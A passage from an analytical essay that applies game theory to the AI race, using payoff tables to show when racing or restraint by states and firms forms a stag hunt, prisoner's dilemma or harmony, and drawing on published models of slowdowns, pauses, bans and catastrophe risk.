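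The crossover does not depend on the loser's payoff. With W at 1, D at 9 and q at 0.2, the table shows what happens if losing becomes nine times worse.

| L | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−1** | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| **−9** | −1 | 0 | −5 | −9 | −1 | 4 | 0.80 |

The higher threshold could be enough to wreck an agreement, but greed is still −1 and the game is still a stag hunt.

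A milder defeat does not change the crossover either, but it can produce a deadlock at low risk, where both players prefer joint racing to joint restraint. If L is 0 instead of −1, two racers share a positive expected prize, and the game is a deadlock when q is below about 5%. It is a prisoner's dilemma between 5% and 10%, and a stag hunt above 10%.

### The chance of coming second

The models disagree because a state can come second under joint restraint in only one of them. If second place becomes one unit worse, a state's payoff in each situation falls by its probability of coming second in that situation.

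| Probability of coming second | Joint restraint (R) | Racing alone (T) | Joint racing (P) | Restraint alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abraham and colleagues, x = 0.25** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| **Papenhausen, q = 0.2** | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the RAND example, a state has a 50% chance of coming second if both hold back, but only a 25% chance if it races alone. Making second place one unit worse therefore lowers R by 0.5 and T by 0.25, so greed rises by 0.25. Part of the temptation to race alone is to reduce the risk of coming second. In Papenhausen's model, a state has no such risk if both hold back or if it builds alone, so R and T do not change. Fear rises in both models, because a state that holds back alone is more likely to come second than one of two racers.

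A worse defeat adds to the temptation to race only if a state is more likely to come second when both sides hold back than when it races alone.

The fear of losing can also discourage cheating, because a state that cheats starts a race it might lose. Suppose the two sides have agreed that neither will build, but a state that is betrayed can restart its own programme and still wins a quarter of the time. With q at 0.05, W at 1, D at 9 and L at −1, greed is 0.025 and the game is just barely a prisoner's dilemma. If L falls to −2, greed drops to about −0.21 and the game becomes a stag hunt with a threshold of about 0.77.

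Benefits that both sides would receive no matter who won show the opposite pattern. Suppose a successful AI system led to new medicines that soon spread to every country. In the RAND model, this raises A and B equally and doesn't change the temptation to race, because the AI still gets built if both sides hold back. In Papenhausen's model it raises greed, because holding back means giving up the medicines.

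The analysis so far assumes that joint restraint is still possible. In David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the race is already under way and each side expects the other to continue. Tan contrasts this with the RAND model, in which the countries choose before the race begins. A state that expects its rival to race compares racing too (P) with holding back alone (S), so greed does not matter, and the harm from a catastrophe that would hit both sides cancels out. Tan concludes that a bigger catastrophe would not deter either side.

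The RAND formula for fear also does not contain c. In Papenhausen's model, fear is (1 − q)(W − L)/2, which depends on the probability of a catastrophe, q, but not on its size. The more likely a catastrophe is, the less it matters who comes first. If q rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while L stays at −1, fear falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

### A slowdown, a temporary pause and a lasting ban

The RAND model fits a slowdown better, because in it both countries keep working towards AGI and one of them gets there first. Amodei proposed this kind of slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The plan would give companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm that they are, but "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

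A cap on computing power may also slow AI progress without stopping it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that even with a cap below the level developers commonly use, better algorithms and training data would continue to improve the systems.

In the RAND model, the two sides have even odds under joint restraint, which fits less well when one side is ahead. Amodei expects coordinated pacing to preserve the United States' lead. Suppose the leader would come second 20% of the time in a joint slowdown and 10% of the time if it raced alone, while the follower would come second 80% of the time in a joint slowdown and 50% of the time if it raced alone. If second place becomes one unit worse, the leader's greed rises by 0.1 and the follower's by 0.3. A slowdown that protects the leader's position would then give the follower more reason to break it as losing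 gets worse.

Fudenberg and Koh model a slowdown with no finish line, in which each of two AI firms earns profits that grow with its own capabilities and shrink with its rival's. Two evenly matched firms can advance together at the speed of safety research without either falling behind. If the yearly risk of disaster is constant once the firms outrun safety research, both do better pacing together than racing together when that risk exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The more a rival's progress lowers a firm's profits, the lower the risk at which joint pacing becomes better than joint racing. This compares R with P, so it does not show whether either firm would be tempted to break away.

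A temporary pause can behave like either model, depending on what the states expect to happen afterwards. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats a pause as a temporary halt to maximise safety, after which one of the two states may still win safely while the other loses safely. Winning safely is always worth 1, so a larger winner's advantage only makes losing worse. It also means that a catastrophe must be worse for a mutual pause to be stable. As in the RAND model, a worse defeat makes joint restraint harder to sustain even when the value of winning is fixed.

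Papenhausen's model can be extended to include a pause. Suppose that after a joint pause there is some chance that the two sides resume the race on equal terms, and that safety research has by then cut the risk of catastrophe in that race from 20% to 5%. If the race doesn't resume, nobody builds. The other assumptions stay the same, with W at 1 and D at 9.

| Chance that the race resumes | Greed if L = −1 | Trust threshold if L = −1 | Greed if L = −9 | Trust threshold if L = −9 |
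|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | −1 | 0.44 | −1 | 0.80 |
| **50%** | −0.78 | 0.51 | 1.13 | None (prisoner's dilemma) |
| **100%** | −0.55 | 0.59 | 3.25 | None (prisoner's dilemma) |

If losing is as bad as winning is good, the game is a stag hunt in every row. If losing is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of a renewed race is above about 24%. A state would then rather race now, while its rival pauses, than join the pause and risk a race later, even though the pause cuts the risk of catastrophe by three quarters.

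How a pause ends therefore affects whether the states want to keep it. Finke warns that if developers are confident a fixed-term agreement will not be renewed, they could spend its final period preparing to speed up. This makes an eventual race more likely and gives each side a reason to start early. Finke recommends a fixed period after which a new organisation, founded at the start of the agreement, would set the conditions for safe development. In the extended model, that would help if it made a renewed race less likely or made second place less damaging by the time the race resumed.

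Papenhausen's assumption that nobody builds best fits a lasting ban, but the best-known proposals are for conditional bans. The Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence at least until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances until AI development can go ahead without catastrophic risks. Under either proposal, the ban could end in a new race, or the conditions for lifting it might never be met. A state that expects the prohibition to last for decades may give little weight to the race that could follow.

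States in an agreement could also lose the race to a country outside it. Finke considers a treaty between NATO members and China, and supposes that a country that hasn't signed suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. To let the signatories respond in time, Finke recommends allowing them to withdraw with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The risk of losing to an outsider brings some of the RAND model's logic back into a ban. If breaking the ban would make that defeat less likely, then the worse the defeat would be, the greater the greed. The notice period works against this temptation among the signatories, because a state that withdraws openly gives the others four months to restart before it can race.

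Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. One reason is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But an authoritarian state might build it first under a slowdown that everyone obeys, while no state would under a ban that everyone obeys. Fear of losing is therefore a stronger reason against a ban than against a slowdown only with some further assumption. A ban might be more likely to fail, or a rival that broke it might gain a larger lead. A state that is already ahead may also expect to win under a slowdown, as Amodei does. Amodei's other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that it can be built safely, do not depend on who wins. They raise the value of building compared with not building, which makes a ban harder to sustain in Papenhausen's model.

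### Objections to the crossover

A commenter on Papenhausen's post objected that the gain from winning might equal or exceed the loss from a catastrophe. A catastrophe kills everyone alive, but a winner could use the resources of a large part of the universe for its own ends. If W equals D, the crossover rises from 10% to 50%, and if W is twice D, it rises to 67%. With q at 0.2 and D at 9, the game turns into a prisoner's dilemma once W exceeds 2.25.

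The commenter doubted that leaders weigh the distant future in this way, but suggested a more personal motive. A leader who expects to die of old age might see superintelligence as a chance to live almost indefinitely. Papenhausen replied that most decision-makers, at least in government, do not currently take life extension into account, although the heads of AI companies might. The commenter expected decision-makers to start doing so around the time they start taking the risk of extinction seriously.

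Longer lives might not depend on winning, however. If the loser's leaders could also use the treatments, W and L would both rise. Starting from W = 1, L = −1, D = 9 and q = 0.2, adding 2 to both W and L gives a prisoner's dilemma with greed at 0.6. Adding 3 gives a deadlock. This objection is therefore a serious problem for the claim that the AI race is a stag hunt. But fear is 0.8 in all three cases, so the objection depends on AI itself becoming more attractive and not on the fear of losing.

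The same commenter thought that most groups in charge of a superintelligence would produce a good future, and that a winner would be unlikely to wipe out the loser. If so, L would be less negative, which would lower fear and the trust threshold without moving the crossover. At low risk, however, it could create a deadlock.

Another exchange in the comments was about the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A second commenter proposed a game in which disaster is certain if anyone builds. Papenhausen replied that this is the case where q equals 1, but that harmony would cover a wider range of risks if a loser's AI could also cause a disaster.

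Suppose that, when both sides build and the winner keeps control of its AI, the loser still loses control of its own with probability q, and that this causes a catastrophe with probability m. With W at 1, L at −1, D at 9 and q at 0.2, increasing m from 0 to 0.5 raises the total risk from a two-sided race from 20% to 28%, and lowers fear from 0.8 to 0.08 and the trust threshold from 0.44 to 0.07. If m is 1, the total risk is 36% and fear is −0.64. The game is then harmony, because the danger added by a second project would outweigh its benefit.

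This change leaves greed at −1, since a state that builds alone has no losing rival whose AI could go wrong. Its effect depends on how bad defeat would be. If L is −9 and m is 1, fear is still 3.2 and the threshold is 0.76, so a state that expected its rival to build would still join the race.

Abraham and colleagues list a similar possibility among the limitations of their model, in which two racers cause no more danger than one. If a second racer adds a cost of e, greed stays the same and fear falls by e. In their stag hunt with fear at 20 and c at 30, an e of 10 lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2, and an e above 20 produces harmony. In the prisoner's dilemma with A at 180, where fear is 40 and greed is 10, an e of 45 makes fear negative but leaves greed positive, which turns the game into chicken.

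## When the danger grows faster than the prize

More capable AI may be worth more to the state that builds it, but it may also be harder to control. The extra value raises T, the payoff for racing alone, and the extra danger lowers it. If the danger grows faster than the value, greed falls, and a prisoner's dilemma can turn into a stag hunt.

If any race brings an expected harm of 2 to each state, the prisoner's dilemma with T at 5, R at 4, P at 2 and S at 0 becomes a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 2/3. T falls to 3, P to 0 and S to −2, while R stays at 4 because nobody races. Greed drops from 1 to −1. Fear stays at 2 because the harm is the same whether one state races or both do, as in the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues. As before, the game would become harmony only if a second racer added enough further danger.

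Papenhausen finds both games in nuclear rivalry. Building weapons lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that gets them first can take 2 from its rival. Greed and fear are both 1, so building is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side can retaliate, a state that strikes alone gets −2, compared with 0 if neither strikes. If the other side is going to strike, striking too brings −4 instead of −5, because it weakens the enemy's forces. Greed is −2 and fear is 1, so using the weapons is a stag hunt with a threshold of 1/3.

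### Why the danger might outgrow the prize

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its developers would be most likely to lose control of it. Even if they kept control, it could concentrate enough power to destroy the liberal democracy that the project was supposed to protect. This is a reason to expect the danger to rise with the prize, but it doesn't show which rises faster.

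Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is more dangerous than its supporters believe and that winning may be worth less, since the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. Both points lower greed. They also partly conflict with Katzke and Futerman's argument. If the advantage is small because AI progresses slowly, that slow progress may also reduce the risk of losing control.

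The danger could also outgrow the prize because states value each additional gain less than the last. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on enforcing AI agreements through hardware, estimates that winning the race is worth at most about 1.5 times as much as cooperating, compared with 2 to 10 times if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, the paper finds that cheating would be rational only if a state's odds of winning were at least about 3 to 1 in its favor.

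Those odds follow if cooperation is worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. A state with a probability p of winning then expects 0.9 × 1.5 × p from cheating, which exceeds 1 only when p is above 74%. If the risk of catastrophe were more than one in three, cheating would not be worthwhile even for a state certain to win. If winning were worth 3 instead of 1.5, the risk would have to be more than two in three to rule out cheating. Whether cheating is worthwhile therefore depends as much on how a government values dominance as on how dangerous it thinks AI is.

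### Where greed and fear disappear

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, calculates how bad a catastrophe must be to change the game. Two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it as safe as possible. Four quantities determine their payoffs:

- The capability gap is one state's lead in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, is the difference between winning safely, which is worth 1, and losing safely, which is worth 1 − W. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
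- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's chance of winning. The higher it is, the less they help.
- The catastrophe cost, C, is the harm to each state if the winner loses control of its system.

The paper assumes that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control and that a winner that paused has none. It bases the 15% on expert surveys, including data from over 2,700 researchers. Between 38% and 51% of those researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. They were not estimating the risk from a state that races against a rival, so the 15% is better read as an assumption than a measurement.

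The paper's cooperation threshold is the value of C at which a state is indifferent between racing and pausing when its rival pauses. This is where greed is zero. The unilateral break threshold is the value of C at which a state is indifferent when its rival races, which is where fear is zero. The formulas are

cooperation threshold = (W / 0.15)(1 − e^(−B))q − 1

unilateral break threshold = (0.85W / 0.15)(e^B − 1)q − 1.

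Here B, the boost from racing, is 0.15 / σ, and q is the probability that the rival wins when both make the same choice, which is 0.5 for evenly matched states. When W is 1 and σ is 0.1, greed disappears at a C of about 1.6 and fear at about 8.9. If W is 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

| C | Greed (W = 1) | Fear (W = 1) | Game and trust threshold (W = 1) | Game and trust threshold (W = 0.7) |
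|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.07 | 0.22 | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt, 0.85 |
| **2** | −0.05 | 0.19 | Stag hunt, 0.79 | Stag hunt, 0.42 |
| **4** | −0.30 | 0.13 | Stag hunt, 0.31 | Stag hunt, 0.12 |
| **6** | −0.54 | 0.08 | Stag hunt, 0.13 | Harmony |
| **10** | −1.03 | −0.03 | Harmony | Harmony |

When W is 1, a C of 1 means that catastrophe is worse than losing by the same amount that winning is better than losing. C is measured relative to the value of winning, so if the prize and the harm both double, C and the game stay the same.

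Greed disappears long before fear because the first racer creates most of the danger. A state that races alone wins about 82% of the time, which exposes both states to a 12% risk of catastrophe. A second racer raises that risk only to 15%. The danger therefore deters a state from starting a race much more than from joining one. A larger C still makes it easier for the states to trust each other. When W is 1, restraint becomes risk-dominant once C exceeds about 2.9.

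Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts one threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8 and the other from 8.9 to about 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins. A higher σ favours restraint because a lone racer then wins only 68% of the time. In this model, evidence that a state would gain little from extra speed therefore supports a pause, whether or not superintelligence is hard to build.

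It also matters why the danger grows. If the technology itself became more dangerous, so that a racing winner lost control 30% of the time with no gain in speed, the thresholds would be about 0.3 and 3.1. If the risk doubled because racers were cutting more corners to go faster, a lone racer in the model would win 95% of the time, and the thresholds would be about 0.6 and 21. Greed disappears sooner in both cases, but reckless racing leaves a player who holds back alone much worse off, so the game remains a stag hunt over a far wider range.

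### When one state is ahead

Roussel and colleagues divide the results into four "worlds". The table uses W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and compares evenly matched states with a case in which the frontrunner leads by 0.2 in capability. In that case, the frontrunner wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice.

| World | Stable result | Values of C at parity | Values of C with a lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
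| **Preemption** | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| **Trust** | Both pause, or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | None |
| **Subversion** | Only the laggard races | None | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In the Subversion world, suppose C is 2. If the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, it still wins 62% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%. The laggard has little to lose and more to gain from racing, since racing against a paused frontrunner raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. As the danger grows, the frontrunner can therefore have reason to pause well before the laggard does.

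The Preemption world also includes games that are not prisoner's dilemmas. With the same lead and C at 1, the frontrunner would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard races whatever the frontrunner does, so both race.

### Two firms that can change speed

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets two firms change their speed of development at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), instead of choosing once. As before, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of α, its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate of β, and safety research advances at speed g. Disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. It can then come at any moment, and would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard is the rate at which disaster arrives.

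If the hazard is constant and exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), two evenly matched firms do better by pacing together, at the speed of safety research, than by racing together. A leading firm whose rival will race regardless would lose (1 − g)α in growth by slowing to the safe speed, so it slows down only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain joint pacing. Between that cutoff and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. The table applies these cutoffs to a hazard of 0.9.

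| g | α | β | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Pacing only |

Raising α from 2 to 3 makes progress more profitable and leaves racing as the only equilibrium. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 makes a rival's progress more harmful, which lowers the value of joint racing but doesn't change what a firm loses by slowing down alone. Faster safety research favours pacing because it brings the safe speed closer to the maximum. Doubling α, β and the hazard together leaves the equilibria unchanged.

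In the middle range, one firm can't get both firms to pace just by slowing down itself. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leading firm is level with safety research and its rival is slightly behind. If the rival is going to race whatever happens, the leader gets 0.3448 by racing immediately and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing. Pacing gives the leader a short period of safety, but it loses its lead.

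A danger that has already grown too far can make a pause less attractive, because systems that are ahead of safety research remain dangerous while the firms wait for it to catch up. Suppose two evenly matched firms face the hazard of 0.9, with g at 0.5, α at 2, β at 1 and a discount rate of 3. They prefer to keep racing if a pause would have to last longer than about 0.12 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm needs to add one unit of capability. Firms can agree on restraint more easily while safety research is still close behind.

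The players in this model are firms that care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, and note that pacing would be easier if the players took wider social losses into account. A state might care more about relative power than a firm does. If two states cared only about relative power, α and β would be nearly equal and the lower cutoff would be close to zero. The states would gain almost nothing from racing together, but each would still be reluctant to slow down alone.

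### Progress that a rival cannot see

In the game so far, each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up. In practice, AI companies have internal models that outsiders know little about. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between developing a model and deploying it. A model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when its developer deploys it.

The lag makes cheating more attractive because the cheater can build a lead before its rival responds. If a firm races in secret for a period L, it gains a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival then races. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs and never reaches the upper one, joint pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. With a hazard of 0.9, g at 0.5, α at 2, β at 1 and a discount rate of 3, the longest lag that sustains joint pacing is about 0.61. If the lag is longer, the firms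 race, and each gets 0.34 instead of the 0.40 it would get from joint pacing.

In the extreme case, the lag is so long that the firms never see each other's choices. Each firm then effectively chooses to race or pace permanently, which brings back the four payoffs of a two-by-two game.

| Hazard | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock |
| **0.9** | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma |
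| **1.5** | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.22 | Stag hunt, threshold 0.49 |

With these payoffs, greed turns negative when the hazard passes 1, which is also the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh find that above this cutoff, joint pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag. But joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so even a very high hazard does not guarantee restraint when firms can hide their progress. Between the cutoffs, secrecy turns a situation where the firms could cooperate into a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress.

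### How the game can change twice

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets the hazard rise as the technology advances. Developing the technology creates the danger, so a firm that stops can safely keep its existing profits if its rival stops too. While the hazard is low, each firm wants to continue regardless of what the other does. Once the hazard is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does.

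In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with their capability. When they are level, pressing ahead raises a firm's profits at a proportional rate of 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, so it overtakes this incentive and the switch comes after about 3.5 units of time. If shares of the prize were twice as sensitive to a lead, the incentive would be 1.3 and the switch would come after about 4.7 units.

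When both firms can see each other stop, they stop by the time of the switch at the latest. If they learn of a stop slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. In a version where a firm might face a rival that never stops, the firms always race forever when trust is low, and may either stop immediately or race forever when trust is intermediate. At intermediate trust, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which destroys the equilibrium in which both stop early, though still faster detection restores it.

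In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China as a game and adds complications in stages. The first version is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but each side's dominant strategy leads to mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each makes the rivalry worse. The last version includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and Root finds that these could create conditions for cooperating on nonproliferation. In this model, more powerful AI strengthens the incentive to compete by making new weapons possible, but it can also weaken that incentive as shared risks accumulate.

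Since both effects can operate at once, the game may change more than once as the stakes rise. The following numbers are only an illustration. Section 2's example of a growing prize and a fixed penalty had greed at 2s − 5 and fear at s, where s stands for the stakes. Now suppose that racing also brings an expected harm of 0.1s². The harm would grow with the square of the stakes if both the probability of a catastrophe and the damage it did rose in proportion to them. Greed is then

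2s − 5 − 0.1s².

If a second racer adds no further danger, fear still equals s. Greed is negative until the stakes reach about 2.9, positive from there to about 17.1, and negative again after that.

| Stakes | Greed | Fear | Trust threshold | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.4 | 2 | 0.59 | Stag hunt |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | None | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | None | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 18 | −1.4 | 18 | 0.93 | Stag hunt |
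| 30 | −35 | 30 | 0.46 | Stag hunt |

Cooperation is initially harder in the second stag hunt than in the first. Greed is −1.4 at stakes of both 2 and 18, but fear is nine times higher at 18, so a state has to be 93% sure that its rival will show restraint, instead of 59%, before doing so itself. Restraint becomes risk-dominant only when the stakes exceed about 28. The states would also reach the second stag hunt after a long period in which each had good reason to race, which is unlikely to have built much trust. A catastrophe could also happen during that period, before the danger had grown enough to make restraint worthwhile.

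### Leaders who doubt the danger

All these results depend on what leaders believe, because a danger they dismiss does not lower the payoff they expect from racing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that puts the risk of losing control at 15% has no greed once C reaches 1.6. If it puts the risk at 5% but expects the same gain in speed, its greed falls to zero only when C reaches about 6.8. When C is 4, the state that believes in the 15% risk has greed of −0.30 and is in a stag hunt, while the one that believes in the 5% risk has greed of 0.11 and is in a prisoner's dilemma, even though a catastrophe would harm both equally.

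Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. Their evidence includes open letters from AI researchers, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence of growing concern, but weaker evidence about C, because C depends on how bad the catastrophe is compared with the value of winning. A government can become more worried about AI and also more convinced that it must be the first to have it.

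Leaders might also accept the danger knowingly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, and that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. If winning matters enough, greed can be positive even with a 15% risk of losing control.

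Believing in the danger can even be a reason to race, if a state thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this incentive the "saviour premium". It equals the harm from a catastrophe, D, multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of keeping their systems safe, so a worse catastrophe gives such a state more reason to deploy first. Suppose a state gives itself a 90% chance and its rival 80%, and deploying the AI costs 8. If D is 100, the premium is 10, and the state would rather deploy first than second even if the prize were worth nothing. If D were 50, the prize would have to be worth at least 3.3 for the state to prefer going first.

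If mutual restraint means that nobody builds AI, neither state has an unsafe rival to preempt, so the premium adds only to fear. But if a state expects its rival to build AI eventually anyway, the premium can also add to greed.

Leaders must also expect the catastrophe to hurt their own country. If a lone racer in Roussel and colleagues' model expected to bear only half the harm, C would have to be twice as high for greed to disappear. Because the harm also falls on the rival, a state cannot protect itself by holding back. If only the state that lost control suffered, fear would disappear at a C of about 3.2 instead of 8.9, and the game would reach harmony much sooner as C rose.

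Tan is more pessimistic, because harm that both sides share cancels out once a race is under way and so deters neither. This creates what Tan calls a "suicide region", in which states deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it. With a 90% chance of safety, D at 100, a deployment cost of 8 and nothing for the loser, the region covers prizes worth between 8.9 and 20. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 31. Tan expects that smaller disasters would not serve as warnings either, since the winner would still take everything. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms likewise race above a critical market size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

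But a state in Tan's suicide region has the preferences of a stag hunt. It would rather deploy first than second, but would most prefer that nobody deployed. Suppose the prize is worth 15, two racers are equally likely to deploy first, and only the first to deploy bears the cost. Greed is then −4.5 and fear is 2.75, which gives a trust threshold of 0.38. Doubling D lowers greed to −14.5 without changing fear, and the threshold falls to 0.16. As Tan argues, a state that is certain its rival will race still races, but one that sees a 20% chance of its rival holding back now does better by holding back too.

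## How one side's temptation becomes the other side's fear

Rivals can have different payoffs. Suppose A has the payoffs of the original stag hunt, where T is 3, and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma, where T is 5. For both, R is 4, P is 2 and S is 0.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

B races whatever A does. A knows this and races too, because it gets 2 from racing against B and 0 from holding back. Joint racing is therefore the only equilibrium, as in a prisoner's dilemma, even though A prefers joint restraint to every other outcome. B's greed leaves A's payoffs unchanged, with A's greed at −1 and its fear at 2, but it guarantees that A will face a racing rival, which is when fear matters.

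This race stops only if B's T falls below 4. A promise from A to hold back would not help, because B would exploit it.

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) traces greed and fear as separate motives for war back to Thucydides, who added honour as a third. The motives are separate within one state, but a rival's greed can lead a state to act on its fear.

### Jervis's four payoffs and the advantage of attack

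In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) examined how states that want only to keep what they have can end up in conflict. The security dilemma is that many steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Some writers use the term for prisoner's dilemmas, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky reserve it for games like the stag hunt.

According to Jervis, cooperation is more likely when joint restraint is worth more (a higher R), when a betrayed state loses less (a higher S), when exploiting a rival brings less (a lower T), and when a breakdown does more harm (a lower P). Cooperation also depends on how strongly each side expects the other to cooperate. In the original stag hunt, changing any one of these payoffs by 1 in the direction that favors cooperation lowers the trust threshold from 2/3 to 1/2.

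However, making a breakdown worse for both sides can backfire. In a prisoner's dilemma, if P (the payoff when both sides defect) falls below S (the payoff for cooperating while the other side defects), the game becomes chicken. A side that can credibly threaten a breakdown can then demand concessions.

Jervis thinks the harm from being the only one to cooperate drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A state that can survive a betrayal can wait to see what its rival does before acting. This is why some American analysts around 1960 thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened silos. A less vulnerable Soviet Union would have less reason to attack out of fear.

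Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Victory then comes quickly and with few losses, which raises T, and a state that waits may lose everything, which lowers S. Suppose each unit of this advantage adds 1 to T and subtracts 1 from S in the original stag hunt.

| Advantage of attack | T | S | Greed | Fear | Trust threshold | Game |
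|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 2/3 | Stag hunt |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 5/6 | Stag hunt |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Border |
| 2 | 5 | −2 | 1 | 4 | None | Prisoner's dilemma |

An advantage for attack lowers S and also makes victory more attractive, so it can turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, which a fall in S alone cannot do.

Leaders act on their belief about whether attack or defence has the advantage, and that belief may be wrong. Bismarck's short wars persuaded European governments that attack had the advantage, and in 1914 each continental power thought whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. Historians have debated whether Germany went to war to expand or to protect its position. Jervis replies that the question is partly misleading, since war looked like the best way to do both. In the war itself, trenches and machine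 guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if governments had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

Nuclear weapons work like an advantage for defence even though no one can defend against them. If both sides can retaliate after an attack, striking first brings destruction instead of victory, which keeps T low.

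### One weapon, two games

Americans debating a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb disagreed about S, the payoff to a country that holds back while its rival does not. Opponents of the programme thought the United States was safe enough to let the Soviet Union take the lead. The programme's advocates, whom Jervis quotes, believed that if the Soviet Union built the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

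Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, give a payoff matrix that can represent this dispute. Two states choose whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, each gets 0. Building costs c, being the only state with the weapon brings a gain of μ, and being the only state without it brings a loss of d. The payoffs are then T = μ − c, R = 0, P = −c and S = −d, so

greed = μ − c and fear = d − c.

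Three groups could have assigned different payoffs to the same bomb. Suppose c is 3 and μ is 2. If d is 4, as the bomb's opponents might have said, the game is a stag hunt with a threshold of 50%. If d is 30, as its advocates might have said, the game is still a stag hunt, but the threshold is about 96%. A third group might have argued that the only side with the bomb could dictate terms to the rest of the world. If that raised μ to 6, greed would be 3 and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

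### When a state does not know its rival's payoffs

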